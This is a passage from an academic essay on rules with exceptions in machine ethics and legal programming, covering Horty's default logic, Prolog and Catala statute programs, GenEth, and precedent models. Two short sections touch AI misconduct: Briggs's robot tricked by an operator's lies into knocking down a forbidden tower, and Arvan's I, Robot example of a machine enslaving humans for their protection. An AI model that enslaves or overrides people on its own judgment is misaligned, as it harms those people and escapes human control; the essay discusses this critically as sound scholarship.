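People accept the generic sentence "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about 1 percent of ticks do. They also accept "ducks lay eggs" although male ducks don't, but they reject "books are paperbacks" although most books are. A generic sentence therefore has some content, since people can judge it false, but it contains no information about how many cases fit it.

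So if you know only that ticks carry Lyme disease and that there is a tick on your arm, you shouldn't conclude that this tick carries it. A supporter of the generic view can argue that the same is true of "lying is wrong". The sentence alone would give no solid support for a verdict about a particular lie, and any confidence we have would come from other things we know about lies. On this view, default rules overstate what moral rules can do. Psychologists have found that people who hear a new generic statement tend to assume the feature is very common, which may explain why the inference feels safer than it is.

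A supporter of defaults could reply that nobody reasons from a single sentence. Parents teach that stealing is wrong because they expect children to act on it, and most of the cases children meet fit the rule. It would be strange to tell a child that the rule doesn't support any conclusion about the sweets in front of her. This is compatible with the generic view, but only if the support comes from the background knowledge that most such cases are alike.

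The shoe rule sounds false as a generic sentence, as "books are paperbacks" does. But linguists and philosophers disagree about what makes generic sentences true, so judging the rule false depends on how it sounds to people who already know that shoes don't matter. Comparing moral rules to generic sentences is a convincing way to classify them, but it doesn't explain much about them.

### What a machine would need

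The shoe rule is false on the statistical reading and on Väyrynen's. It is also false on Lance and Little's if there is a way to identify the privileged conditions. All three readings depend on information that isn't in the rule's wording, and so does any decision about which defaults to use.

| Reading of the clause | Can the rule be false? | Does it guide a new case? | What a machine would need |
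|---|---|---|---|
| A licence to infer | No, though its conclusions can | Yes | Known exceptions, and a quick way to search them |
| Every failure has an independent explanation | Yes, but the test lets in irrelevant rules | Mostly after a failure | A way to diagnose failures and to test relevance |
| What usually happens | Yes | Yes, with a probability | Counts of similar cases with known outcomes |
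| Privileged conditions | Yes, if someone can identify them independently | In cases close to the standard one | A description of the standard case |
| The rule's rationale | Yes | Once someone states the rationale | A rationale in terms the machine can check |
| A generic sentence | Yes, though its truth conditions are disputed | Very little | Separate information about how common exceptions are |

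A machine can use more than one of these approaches. It could treat the engine rule as a default and count how often the default fails. If the engine doesn't start in fifty of a thousand attempts with no known obstacle, the programmer can estimate how often the catch-all clause covers a cause that the rule doesn't name. The independent-explanation test can then guide the search for those causes, and any cause that recurs should get its own named exception.

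The borrowed book is a harder case. A library's computer could check its records to see who legally owns the book, but a rationale based only on ownership would still require returning the weapons to the madman.

So the vacuity argument fails as a general proof, because a clause that covers unlisted exceptions can mean more than "unless the rule fails". It is still a fair criticism of a programmer who writes only "unless something prevents it". That clause can make the machine act, as McCarthy claimed, but it would do so equally well in the rule about shoes.

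## Moral reasons written as default rules

A default rule lets a machine act when it has no record of anything unusual. Moral cases often involve several considerations at once, so the machine also needs a way to combine them. The philosopher John Horty proposed one in the paper *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) and developed it in a book of the same title (2012). His central idea is that a reason is the premise of a default rule. For example, the fact that you borrowed weapons is a reason to return them because a default rule leads from borrowing to returning.

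Horty adapts Reiter's default logic, and *The Logic of Reasons* (2018) sketches the result alongside Pollock's older theory of defeaters. All his defaults are normal, so the rule "Borrowed : Return / Return" shortens to "Borrowed ⇒ Return", with a double arrow to distinguish it from a strict rule. Thomason (2012), in a review also called *Reasons as Defaults*, remarks that the logic is fairly simple to state because Horty postpones the technical complications.

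### Two reasons and a ranking

Plato's case needs two defaults:

d1: Borrowed ⇒ Return

d2: Dangerous ⇒ ¬Return

"Dangerous" means the owner is likely to hurt someone with the weapons. Suppose preventing an injury matters more than repaying a debt, so d2 ranks above d1.

Horty calls any set of defaults that the machine might act on a scenario. He then defines three terms, each relative to a scenario:

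- A default is triggered if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the defaults in the scenario.
- A default is conflicted if the opposite of its conclusion follows from them.
- A default is defeated if some triggered default with a higher rank supports the opposite conclusion.

The machine accepts a scenario if the scenario contains exactly the defaults that are triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A further condition excludes defaults supported only by themselves, such as "Return ⇒ Return". This definition of defeat is simple, and *Defaults with Priorities* (Horty, 2007) covers defeat in more detail.

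If the facts are Borrowed and Dangerous, there are four scenarios to check:

| Defaults in the scenario | Defaults that pass the test | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| None | d2 | No |
| d1 | None | No |
| d2 | d2 | Yes |
| d1 and d2 | None | No |

In the row for d1, the conclusion "Return" makes d2 conflicted. But d2 is still triggered and ranks higher, so it defeats d1, and neither default passes. In the last row the two conclusions contradict each other, so both defaults are conflicted. Only the scenario with d2 alone survives, so the machine concludes that you should keep the weapons.

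In that scenario d1 is defeated but still triggered, so the loan still counts as a reason to return the weapons. Ross thought of prima facie duties in the same way, since a weightier duty can outweigh one without cancelling it. Once your friend recovers, the programmer deletes Dangerous from the facts, and the machine derives that you should return the weapons without needing a rule about recovery.

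Without the ranking, the machine would accept both the d1 and d2 scenarios, and a sceptical machine would give you no instruction about the weapons. Horty also describes an account on which you ought to do whatever at least one accepted scenario supports, so you ought to return the weapons and also ought not to. Someone in a real moral dilemma may find that this describes his situation better, but neither approach determines which of the two a machine should do.

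### Switching a reason off

A ranking is the wrong tool for the stolen book, because the loan gives you no reason at all to return the book to the thief. For cases like this, Horty lets the machine draw conclusions about the defaults themselves. The statement Out(d1) means that d1 is out of play, and a default no longer counts as triggered if the scenario implies that it is out. The exception for stolen goods is then another default:

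d3: Stolen ⇒ Out(d1)

If the facts are Borrowed and Stolen, the machine accepts only the scenario containing d3. In that scenario d1 isn't triggered, so the loan isn't a reason. The machine doesn't conclude that you should keep the book or take it to the library unless somebody adds a default about stolen goods.

Horty uses exclusion both for undercutting defeaters and for what Joseph Raz called exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In Raz's example, a father has promised his wife to consider only their son's interests when choosing his school. If a school were so expensive that the father had to give up plans of his own, that would normally count against it, but the promise excludes this reason without outweighing it.

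An excluding default can be excluded too. The thief who had promised to take the book back, and then turned out to be planning to sell it, needs two more defaults:

d4: Confessed ⇒ Out(d3)

d5: Selling ⇒ Out(d4)

Together with d1 and d3, these defaults lead to the same conclusions about returning the book as the strict rule with all its exception clauses, but the author can add each default without editing the others.

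### The answer to Dancy

Dancy illustrates holism with colours. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue.

In Horty's logic, having taken the drug excludes the default from "looks red" to "is red", and a separate default leads from "looks red, and you have taken the drug" to "is blue". The appearance therefore supports opposite conclusions in the two cases, although the same general defaults apply in both. Even if Dancy is right that reasons change their force from case to case, it doesn't follow that there are no principles behind them.

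McKeever and Ridge made much the same logical point. Horty adds what a programmer needs, a procedure for computing which reasons hold in a given case. But his logic starts from defaults that someone has already written, so it doesn't answer the argument from shapelessness that no finite set of them would cover every case.

### Rules about rankings

Ranking the reasons may also just move the open-ended list of exceptions from "return what you have borrowed" to the ranking. "Preventing injury outranks repaying a debt" is itself a rule with exceptions. If the borrowed weapons are wooden practice swords, and the worst your friend could do with them is bruise somebody, perhaps you should return them.

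Horty's reply is to let defaults produce the rankings. Write d1 ≺ d2 for "d2 outranks d1":

p1: Dangerous ⇒ d1 ≺ d2

p2: Wooden ⇒ d2 ≺ d1

Suppose the programmer also enters, as a fact, that p2 outranks p1. The machine now tests each scenario using the ranking that the scenario itself implies:

1. It tries p2 together with d1. These imply that d1 outranks d2, and that you return the swords.
2. In this scenario p2 defeats p1, and d1 defeats d2.
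3. Nothing defeats p2 or d1, so the machine accepts the scenario.
4. It tries p1 together with d2. But p2 is still triggered and outranks p1, so p1 is defeated and the scenario fails.

No other scenario passes, so the machine concludes that you should return the swords.

Any fixed ranking between promises and helpfulness gets either the ordinary promise or the car accident wrong. Defaults about rankings remove this limitation by letting the order depend on the case, and the same logic handles both the reasons and their weights.

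Horty's logic doesn't settle where the rankings come from. Someone had to decide that p2 outranks p1. A further default could supply that ranking, but it might have exceptions too. Sooner or later, whoever writes the rules must either enter a ranking as a fact or leave a conflict unresolved, and nothing in the logic indicates whether wooden swords deserve an exception. So the objection is right that Horty hasn't made the list of exceptions any more complete. But he has made it easier to correct, since the rule writer can change how wooden swords affect the ranking without changing the rule about debts.

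Reiter proved that a theory with only normal defaults always has an extension, but exclusion removes that guarantee. Suppose a default d has no premise and its conclusion is Out(d). If a scenario leaves d out, d is triggered and belongs in it, but if the scenario includes d, d is excluded and doesn't belong. The machine therefore has no acceptable scenario. Nobody would write such a rule on purpose, but a longer loop of rules that exclude one another could cause the same problem and would be much harder to spot.

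### Vaccination and consent

Horty suggested treating simple obligations, such as "you ought to get vaccinated", as defaults. Dennis and Perea del Olmo turned this suggestion into a working program, described in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, which they presented at a 2021 workshop on computational machine ethics. They used an existing logic that translates easily into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules.

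Their logic has strict rules, rules with exceptions, and "defeaters", which can block a conclusion but can't establish one. When one rule supports doing something and another supports not doing it, the program reaches neither conclusion unless one of the rules ranks higher. Without a ranking, it would give no advice about Plato's weapons.

The first test covered the Covid-19 rules. Everyone ought to get vaccinated and wear a mask, except people who have a medical reason not to. Unvaccinated people ought not to go to work or to the pub, but for key workers a defeater lifts the ban on going to work without creating a duty to go. The test cases were two unvaccinated women. For Ms C., a key worker with a medical reason to avoid the vaccine, the program concluded that she ought to wear a mask and stay out of the pub. For Ms L., who has neither exemption, it concluded that she ought to do the same,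 and also get vaccinated and stay away from work.

Dennis and Perea del Olmo see keeping rules separate from exceptions as a key advantage. They argue that the people affected can understand "everyone ought to wear a mask" more easily than a version that includes every exemption. When the guidance changes, someone can add an exception without editing the existing rules. They report no test of whether people found the rules easier to read.

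The second case study involves consent. Mrs A., 88, is in hospital with severe anaemia, which may come from bleeding in her stomach. Without treatment the bleeding could kill her, but she refuses even to be examined. The rules lead from the anaemia to a risk of death, and then to duties to treat her, examine her and obtain her consent. A refusal blocks treatment unless the patient is not in her right mind. Because anaemia can impair judgement, one rule presumes that a patient with anaemia is not in her right mind. Under a higher-ranked rule, a patient who has a living will, a formal statement of wishes made in advance, is presumed to be in her right mind.

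The researchers tried three versions of the case:

| What the program has on record | What it says the doctor ought to do |
|---|---|
| Anaemia only | Obtain consent, examine, treat, consult the next of kin |
| Anaemia and a refusal | The same four things |
| Anaemia, a refusal and a living will | Nothing |

The middle row is worrying because Mrs A.'s refusal makes no difference. The rules treat anyone with anaemia as not in her right mind by default, and they lack the obvious exception, "unless a doctor has assessed her and found her capable of deciding". It is also unclear how the program reaches this result, because under the published definitions anything entered as a fact counts as proved, and a proved refusal seems to be enough to block the treatment.

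The last row gives an acceptable result through faulty reasoning. A living will shows what Mrs A. wanted when she wrote it, but it is no evidence that she is thinking clearly now. The program would also count a confused patient as being in her right mind if her living will asked for treatment, so her refusal today would block the treatment she had asked for. Since the rule about refusals is a defeater, it only stops the program from concluding that the doctor ought to treat Mrs A. and never leads it to conclude that the doctor ought to leave her alone.

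### Obligations that come in order

Dennis and Perea del Olmo were more concerned about sequences of actions. In the first version of the case, the program recommends both obtaining consent and examining Mrs A, but it doesn't represent that consent must come first or that the duty to examine her depends on her answer. They could have made consent a condition of the duty to examine, but they would then have needed a separate rule telling the doctor to ask for consent, even though the doctor has to ask only because an examination is due.

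They met a related problem with vaccine passports. Under their rules, a government ought to enable international travel, and vaccine passports would enable it, but the program couldn't infer that the government ought to introduce the passports. They suggest that the logic should allow the inference that if someone ought to bring about Y, and doing X brings about Y, then that person ought to do X.

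This would be far too permissive as a strict rule, because it would justify abolishing all border checks to enable travel. It would need exceptions as a default for means that are harmful, wasteful or unnecessary, and that list looks as hard to complete as any other list of exceptions. Planners like STRIPS already search for actions that achieve a goal, but a moral planner would have to judge each action along the way as well as the goal.

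Dennis and Perea del Olmo acknowledge that the program's conclusions are only as ethical as the rules and rankings people give it. One remedy they mention is to learn the rankings from cases ethicists have already judged.

### Learning a principle from judged cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had built programs that do this, starting from Ross's duties. Hooker and Kim explain the method in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* with one of the Andersons' examples. A machine reminds a patient to take a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable, but she doesn't want to take it at the prescribed time. The question is whether the machine should notify a supervisor.

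Each option gets three scores, for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy:

Notify: (0, 1, −2)

Don't notify: (0, −1, 2)

Notifying scores 2 points higher on doing good and 4 points lower on autonomy, and the ethicists judge that notifying is wrong. After collecting several cases with their verdicts, the program uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a general rule that fits every example. The resulting principle is roughly that a healthcare worker should challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and would either cause any harm or sacrifice a large benefit.

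The method needs few examples. Anderson, Anderson and Armen tested an early version, MedEthEx, on a type of dilemma with 18 combinations of the three duties. Four training cases were enough to produce a principle that covered the other combinations. GenEth, the later and more general program, builds principles for any field through dialogue with ethicists. In the Andersons' test of GenEth, ethicists agreed with its judgements on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88 percent.

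A complete principle is possible because the eighteen combinations form a closed world, like the 32 states in Amarel's version of the missionaries puzzle. Exceptions still matter because they affect the scores. Somebody has to decide whether a feverish patient's refusal scores 2 for autonomy or something lower. In the case of the borrowed book, GenEth's principle could give the right answer only if the score for keeping faith with the lender already reflected the theft, and the principle doesn't supply that score.

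The program also needs ethicists who agree. *GenEth* argues that agreement is likely in the areas where people will use such machines, because we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. That is plausible for medicine reminders. Hooker and Kim (not Brad Hooker, the rule utilitarian) object that intuitions vary with morally irrelevant details, and that there is little evidence that ethicists' intuitions are better than other people's. The Andersons would keep machines from deciding where ethicists disagree, but Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may face a situation where doing nothing is also a choice.

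They also think the scores misrepresent autonomy. Suppose a company could raise its share price by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison, and ten thousand shareholders would each gain one point of benefit. They argue that the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to rule this out, yet with a single shareholder −2 would be enough. This objection assumes that the program adds up benefits across people. The principle about challenging patients needs no such sum, because it compares degrees of harm and benefit for only one patient. The Andersons would need some other way to represent ten thousand shareholders.

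Hooker and Kim propose deriving rules from a version of Kant's test. Each action has a list of the agent's reasons, and the agent must be able to believe that those reasons would still apply if everyone who had them acted the same way. The list must be as general as the agent's real reasoning, so that no one can pass the test by adding irrelevant detail. An ambulance driver who uses his siren to get to a meeting with his boss would also use it to collect his children on time. His real reason is therefore that punctuality matters to him, and it fails the test because the city would crack down if every driver did the same.

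This is a more precise form of the usual Kantian answer to Anscombe. But Hooker and Kim also require the reasons to be sufficient, so that the agent acts whenever they all apply. A programmer who writes down a machine's reasons would then have to list every condition that would stop it from acting, and nobody can finish that list either.

### One rule and a tower of cans

All these programs start from a description that a person has already put into the right terms. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs asks what a robot would need to obey a single rule without that help. In his thought experiment, a robot in a room with coloured towers of soda cans must not knock down any tower that doesn't belong to its operator, and the red tower belongs to somebody else.

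The robot refuses the command to knock down the red tower of cans. The operator then turns it to face the tower and tells it to go straight ahead, and it drives into the tower because it lacks the rule that driving into a tower destroys it. The programmer can add that rule, but it may not cover cases where the red tower is hidden behind another one or a neighbouring tower falls onto it. If the robot can also throw things and repaint towers, there are many more indirect ways to break the rule against knocking down the red tower. Even if the programmer wrote all the necessary rules, the robot could get stuck working through their consequences.

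The operator can also lie. Briggs imagines a series of improved robots:

1. A robot that believes everything it hears knocks down the red tower when the operator claims that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green.
2. A robot that trusts its own sensors over the operator rejects that story, but it accepts the claim that the owner has just given the tower away.
3. A robot that stops believing the operator after any forbidden command can't be fooled like this. It also becomes useless when an honest user mixes up the towers, because it won't listen to the correction.

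To tell a mistake from bad intent, Briggs suggests that the robot should ask whether the operator knows the rule, knows what the command will do, and still wants it done. If the robot points out that going straight would knock down the red tower, an honest operator will probably apologise and change the command. Briggs admits that it is hard to judge people's honesty from their own answers.

The rule about towers is correct in all of these cases, so none of the failures is an exception to it. The qualification problem now arises in the conditions that the rule depends on, such as "this action will knock down a tower" and "the tower belongs to the operator". Horty's logic can represent the operator's lie as an undercutting defeater that excludes the default "if he says so, believe it", but the robot has to detect the lie before it can apply the defeater.

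### Too strict or too loose

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Marcus Arvan argues that the whole approach faces a dilemma. If programmers fix the interpretation of a moral principle, the machine will act in ways that most people find wrong. If they leave the interpretation open, the machine can interpret the principle in a way that permits terrible acts. He adds that a third option, learning from how people behave, would reproduce human failings.

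His example of a strict rule is a ban on ever starting to use physical force against a person. Most people would allow force to pull someone off an unsafe bridge. Adding an exception for bridges "just pushes the problem back a step", because people disagree on the list of exceptions, and on what "innocent" or "killing" means in the exceptions they accept.

Mrs A.'s case supports part of this. Her doctors would want to judge whether she is thinking clearly, but the program uses a blood count instead. Default rules let the author correct this later, but "in her right mind" still means only what the current rules define it to mean.

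The argument from disagreement is weaker. People disagree about when to override a refusal, so any rule will displease somebody, but so will the decisions of any human doctor, however flexible. Disagreement is also a matter of degree, as the 123 answers out of 140 suggest.

Arvan's example of a rule that is too loose comes from the film *I, Robot*, in which a computer that must not allow humans to come to harm decides to enslave them for their own protection. Arvan argues that forbidding this interpretation would again be too strict, because temporarily enslaving everyone might be justified if it were the only way to prevent a nuclear war that would kill the whole human race.

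His dilemma is least convincing here. A designer could accept that the machine would get the nuclear case wrong, because that case is extremely unlikely and a machine that is free to consider enslaving people is dangerous every day. Brad Hooker defends simple rules with the same kind of argument, that a rule can be too strict for some imaginable case and still be the best one to install.

A program can also treat its terms differently, applying a fixed test for who owns the red tower but asking a person whether Mrs A. is fit to decide. Arvan's own solution also relies on people. He argues that we settle such questions by imagining different futures and negotiating with each other, and that machines could learn to do this better than we do. Asking is practical for a robot that has stopped in front of a tower, but there is no time for it when a car is about to hit someone.

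## Law: exceptions listed by authority and added by precedent

Programs already calculate people's taxes and benefits by applying rules full of exceptions. The programmers who write them have an advantage over someone writing moral rules for a robot, because in law somebody has the authority to decide the exceptions. Legislatures write them into statutes, and courts add more as they decide cases.

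### Hart's "unless"

In "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights" (1949), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart claimed that a list of necessary and sufficient conditions can't define some legal concepts. A student may learn that a contract requires an offer, an acceptance and usually something given in return. But she doesn't understand contracts until she also learns what can defeat one, such as fraud, threats or insanity. The word "unless" therefore has to follow the list of conditions.

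Hart argued that requiring both parties to consent freely doesn't avoid the "unless", because "free consent" only sums up the defences, and you need to know them before you can apply it. According to Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, this is perhaps the first clear statement that legal concepts are defeasible. Hart later disavowed his own paper, but Loui notes that even its critics liked this part of it. Holton reports Hart's later view that a legal rule binds people even though nobody can state all its exceptions.

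The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Exceptions* (1991) that a rule with an exception is often just a narrower rule in different wording. "Do not kill, except in self-defence" needs an exception because "kill" covers more than the rule is meant to forbid. If English had a word that meant killing other than in self-defence, the rule could use it and need no exception.

Schauer is right when the list of exceptions is finished, since a broad rule with those exceptions forbids the same acts as a narrower rule without them. But if the list is unfinished, nobody can write the narrower rule. The wording can also matter when evidence is missing, because it may indicate who has to prove what.

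### Who has to prove the exception

Suppose Tom sues Maya for the price of a piano she agreed to buy, and she answers that he threatened her. Tom has to prove the agreement, and Maya has to prove the threat. If neither has any evidence about the threat, Tom wins, even though nobody has shown that he didn't threaten her. Under the narrower rule "agreements made without threats are binding", you would expect Tom to have to prove he made no threat, and he would lose.

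The burden of proof is the obligation to prove something, and to lose if you can't. Lawyers can divide it in different ways. In English criminal law, a defendant who claims self-defence needs only some evidence for it, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt. A defendant who pleads insanity must prove it, though only on the balance of probabilities.

A burden of proof makes an open "unless" usable in practice. A defender of the engine rule can always say that something must have prevented the start, but Maya can't win by saying that something must have been wrong with the agreement, because she has to name the defect and prove it before the trial ends. The search for exceptions also falls to someone with a reason to find them, whereas a machine with a default rule usually searches only its own records. However, the burden of proof doesn't determine which facts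 count as exceptions. For example, Maya still has to pay if she proves that she was in a bad mood when she agreed.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

In 1983, researchers at Imperial College London translated much of the new British Nationality Act into Prolog. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) reports that Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The complete Act came to about 500 rules.

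Section 11 is typical. It made certain people British citizens on the day the Act took effect, apart from those whom subsection (2) excluded. That subsection contained an "unless" of its own. In simplified form, the rules are:

x becomes a citizen if x held the earlier citizenship, x had the right of abode, and not [subsection (2) excludes x]

subsection (2) excludes x if P and not [Q]

Prolog interprets "not" as negation as failure, so "not Q" counts as true when every way of proving Q has failed. The program tries to prove that subsection (2) excludes someone, and if it can't, it treats that person as a citizen. This applies the closed-world assumption to exceptions, and it is safe as long as the program contains every relevant provision. Sergot and colleagues warn that finding all of them is notoriously difficult in law.

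Negation as failure gave the wrong answer about abandoned babies. Under section 1, a child born in the United Kingdom is a citizen if either parent is a citizen or is settled there. A newborn found abandoned counts as meeting these conditions "unless the contrary is shown". The program therefore has to check that nobody has shown that the parents don't qualify, which involves two negatives:

not [not (a parent qualifies)]

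Suppose nobody knows who the parents are, and Prolog treats both negatives as failures of proof:

1. The program can't prove that a parent qualifies.
2. It concludes that neither parent qualifies.
3. It treats the contrary as shown, and the baby doesn't become a citizen under this rule.

The Act is meant to do the opposite. The outer "not" should mean that nobody has proved something, but the inner "not" requires a finding that neither parent qualifies. Sergot and colleagues worked around this by having the program ask the user about the parents' status only after both parents had been identified. If either parent is unknown, the baby is a citizen.

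The program could be hard to change. Sadri had begun with a simple relation, "x is a parent of y". Later sections of the Act excluded a father's illegitimate children but allowed them to become legitimate if their parents married. The relation then had to include a date, and every rule that used it as a condition had to change. Sergot and colleagues found that once the program had hundreds of rules, the difficulty of a change was "largely a matter of luck". Keeping exceptions separate didn't help when a new provision changed what an existing term meant.

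### Catala and the tax on selling a house

Legal scholars have usually treated applying a statute as deduction once they agree on what its words mean. Lawsky (2018), in *A Logic for Statutes*, uses examples mainly from United States tax law to argue that default logic fits at least some of this reasoning better. Someone could in principle combine a tax rule and all its exceptions into a single strict rule, as Schauer's argument suggests. But Congress doesn't write the law that way, and a programmer who combined them would have to rewrite the rule after each amendment.

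Lawsky also advised on Catala, a programming language for statutes that has exceptions built into its syntax. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, demonstrate it on section 121 of the United States tax code. People who sell their main home at a profit can exclude the gain from their income if they owned and lived in the home for at least two of the previous five years. The limit on the exclusion is $250,000, or $500,000 for married couples who file a joint return and meet certain conditions. In simplified Catala, the limit looks like this:

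```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap
  under condition qualifying_joint_return
  consequence equals $500,000
```

For a gain of $400,000, the program works as follows:

1. It checks the exceptions before it uses the general definition.
2. If the sellers don't file a qualifying joint return, no exception applies. The limit is $250,000, and they pay tax on the other $150,000.
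3. If they do, the exception sets the limit at $500,000, and they pay no tax on the gain.

Another exception in Section 121 gives some widows and widowers the higher limit. If two exceptions apply to the same return and the programmer hasn't said which takes precedence, Catala stops with an error, even if both set the limit at $500,000. For a tax program, stopping makes more sense than picking one default, as a credulous machine would, because lawyers can then decide whether the mistake is in the code or the statute.

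Merigoux and colleagues originally let the program compute priorities as it ran, which Horty's defaults about rankings also allow. They found the result nearly impossible to explain, and none of the American or French statutes they examined needed this feature. The exceptions in those statutes formed a fixed tree, much like ripple-down rules, so the programmer could write the order of priority into the code.

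They then translated the French rules on family benefits, set out in 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. Their test cases gave the same results as the official online simulator. But the simulator didn't cover children in the care of social services, so they read its source code and found that it lacked an exception. In France's overseas territories, the income cap on the benefits doesn't apply to families with one child. The code has since been corrected.

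That exception was already in the Social Security Code, so anyone could check the program against the text. The builders of a medical expert system usually have no such text to check their program against.

Checking the code against the law still isn't easy. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 law students with no programming experience part of the section 121 program, with one comparison deliberately reversed. After a short briefing and a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of those seven had spotted the error. The researchers find this very encouraging for a two-hour introduction, but the result also suggests that lawyers would need more training before anyone relied on their approval.

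### Rules of the road

Traffic law also consists largely of rules with exceptions. In Queensland, where people drive on the left, a driver must not overtake a vehicle on its left. But he may do so if that vehicle is signalling and turning right, and if it is safe to pass. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic Rule Formalization for Autonomous Vehicle*, encode a Queensland overtaking rule in defeasible deontic logic, which combines default rules with obligations, prohibitions and permissions. A simplified encoding of the rule about passing on the left might be:

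r1: Overtaking ⇒ passing on the left is forbidden

r2: TurningRight ∧ Signalling ∧ Safe ⇒ passing on the left is permitted

If r2 outranks r1, the car may pass on the left but has no duty to.

The method is meant to handle vague terms as well as exceptions. The exception above uses the word "safe", and whether it is safe to pass depends partly on what the other driver will do next. A car therefore faces the planner's qualification problem when it applies the legal rule r2. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) lists the qualification problem among the serious limitations of purely symbolic methods, and notes that most reasoning about norms needs some knowledge of the world.

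Drivers also make exceptions that aren't in the rules. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, most people will carefully cross a solid white line to pass it. A car that instead waits for the lorry to be towed may be fully obeying the law. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) points out that an autonomous vehicle has to take account of human behaviour that goes beyond the written rules.

### How precedents add exceptions

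Courts can add exceptions without changing the text of a statute. In common-law systems, where earlier decisions bind later courts, they often do this by distinguishing a case. Holton (2012), in *Modeling Legal Rules*, explains that a court may do so when routinely applying a rule would cause an injustice. The court concedes that the case appears to fall under the rule, but finds a difference that justifies another result.

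Horty's reason model of precedent, as set out in *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022), describes how past decisions limit a court. Each case has a set of factors, each favouring one side. A precedent records the factors, the outcome and the court's reason, which consists of one or more factors favouring the winner. The decision gives that reason priority over any combination of the loser's factors in that case. A later court may decide a new case either way, as long as its decision doesn't reverse an existing priority.

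In two invented cases, an owner wants something back before the borrower has finished with it. Two factors favour the owner, who lent the item ("Lent") and needs it ("Needed"). Two favour the borrower, who hasn't finished a job with it ("Unfinished") and fears that the owner will hurt someone ("Dangerous").

1. In the ladder case, the factors are Lent, Needed and Unfinished. The court orders the borrower to return the ladder and gives "Lent" as its reason. From now on, Lent outranks Unfinished.
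2. In the axe case, the factors are Lent, Needed and Dangerous. The court lets the borrower keep the axe and gives "Dangerous" as its reason. This doesn't contradict the ladder case, which didn't involve danger. From now on, Dangerous outranks Lent and Needed, even together.

The rule "return what you have borrowed" now has an exception for dangerous owners. These two precedents already settle some new cases:

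| Factors in the new case | What the court may order | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lent, Unfinished | Return only | The ladder case ranks Lent above Unfinished |
| Lent, Needed, Unfinished, Dangerous | Keep only | The axe case ranks Dangerous above Lent and Needed |
| Lent, Dangerous, Wooden | Either | No court has compared Dangerous with Lent and Wooden together |

The last row is the case of the wooden practice swords. If the court orders their return, its reason has to mention the wood, because Lent alone can't outrank Dangerous. The decision then adds an exception to the exception, and nobody has to edit the earlier cases.

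The reason a court gives affects how much its decision binds later courts. The court in the ladder case relied on Lent alone, so a later court can't let a borrower finish the job even when the owner doesn't need the ladder. It could have done so if the first court had relied on Lent and Needed together.

The model requires each factor to favour the same side in every case, but Dancy, as a holist about reasons, denies that they must. In the case of the stolen book, "Lent" would still count in the thief's favour. A court could reach the right result by recording the theft as a stronger factor on the other side, but that priority would wrongly imply that the loan was a reason that the theft outweighed. Horty's other logic handles this better because it can exclude the loan as a reason.

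The rule that courts must follow precedent has its own exceptions, and *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) represents two of them. A court may overrule an earlier case if it has the power to do so, and a decision may lose its binding force if the court that made it disregarded a precedent it had to follow. A legal program therefore needs a record of which court decided each case and when, as well as the factors in each case.

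In *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022), Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed giving machines norms in the same way. People decide particular cases, and the machine has to respect the resulting priorities. One of their examples is a robot that looks after children. Nobody has to write all of the robot's rules in advance, and different people can contribute decisions at different times.

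The reason model, unlike GenEth's general principle, shows when earlier decisions leave a question open, as they do with the wooden swords. A robot could then ask a person, whose answer would become another precedent. But the robot can recognise an open question only if it detects the new factor. If it cannot represent what the swords are made of, it will treat the case like the axe case and refuse to return them.

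### Cases the authorities left open

These programs work largely because the law can make a list of exceptions complete by decree. Someone whom subsection (2) doesn't exclude becomes a citizen under section 11. If Parliament forgot to exclude a group, a program that treats its members as citizens still applies the Act correctly.

Researchers also chose laws that suited their methods. Merigoux and colleagues limit Catala to areas such as taxes and benefits, where applying the law normally requires little human judgement. Sergot and colleagues chose the Nationality Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and no court had yet interpreted it. But the Act still contains phrases such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse". Their program assumes that such conditions are met and includes the assumption in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character", so an official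 still has to judge Peter's character.

A rule can need an exception even when its words are clear. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) discusses a disagreement about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart thought such a rule has a core of clear cases surrounded by uncertain ones. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied with the example of veterans who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it's doubtful that the rule should keep it out. Defining "vehicle" more precisely wouldn't help, because the problem is a missing exception.

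Many legal systems cover some unlisted exceptions with a general defence of necessity. The Model Penal Code, which American lawyers drafted as a guide for state legislatures, allows people to break a criminal law when they believe they must do so to avoid a greater harm than the one the law was meant to prevent. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin, for example. A programmer could add "and not [necessity]" to the rule against breaking in, but negation as failure works only if the program has a list of ways to prove necessity. The hiker's lawyer can present circumstances that nobody has put on such a list, and a judge or jury decides which harm was greater.

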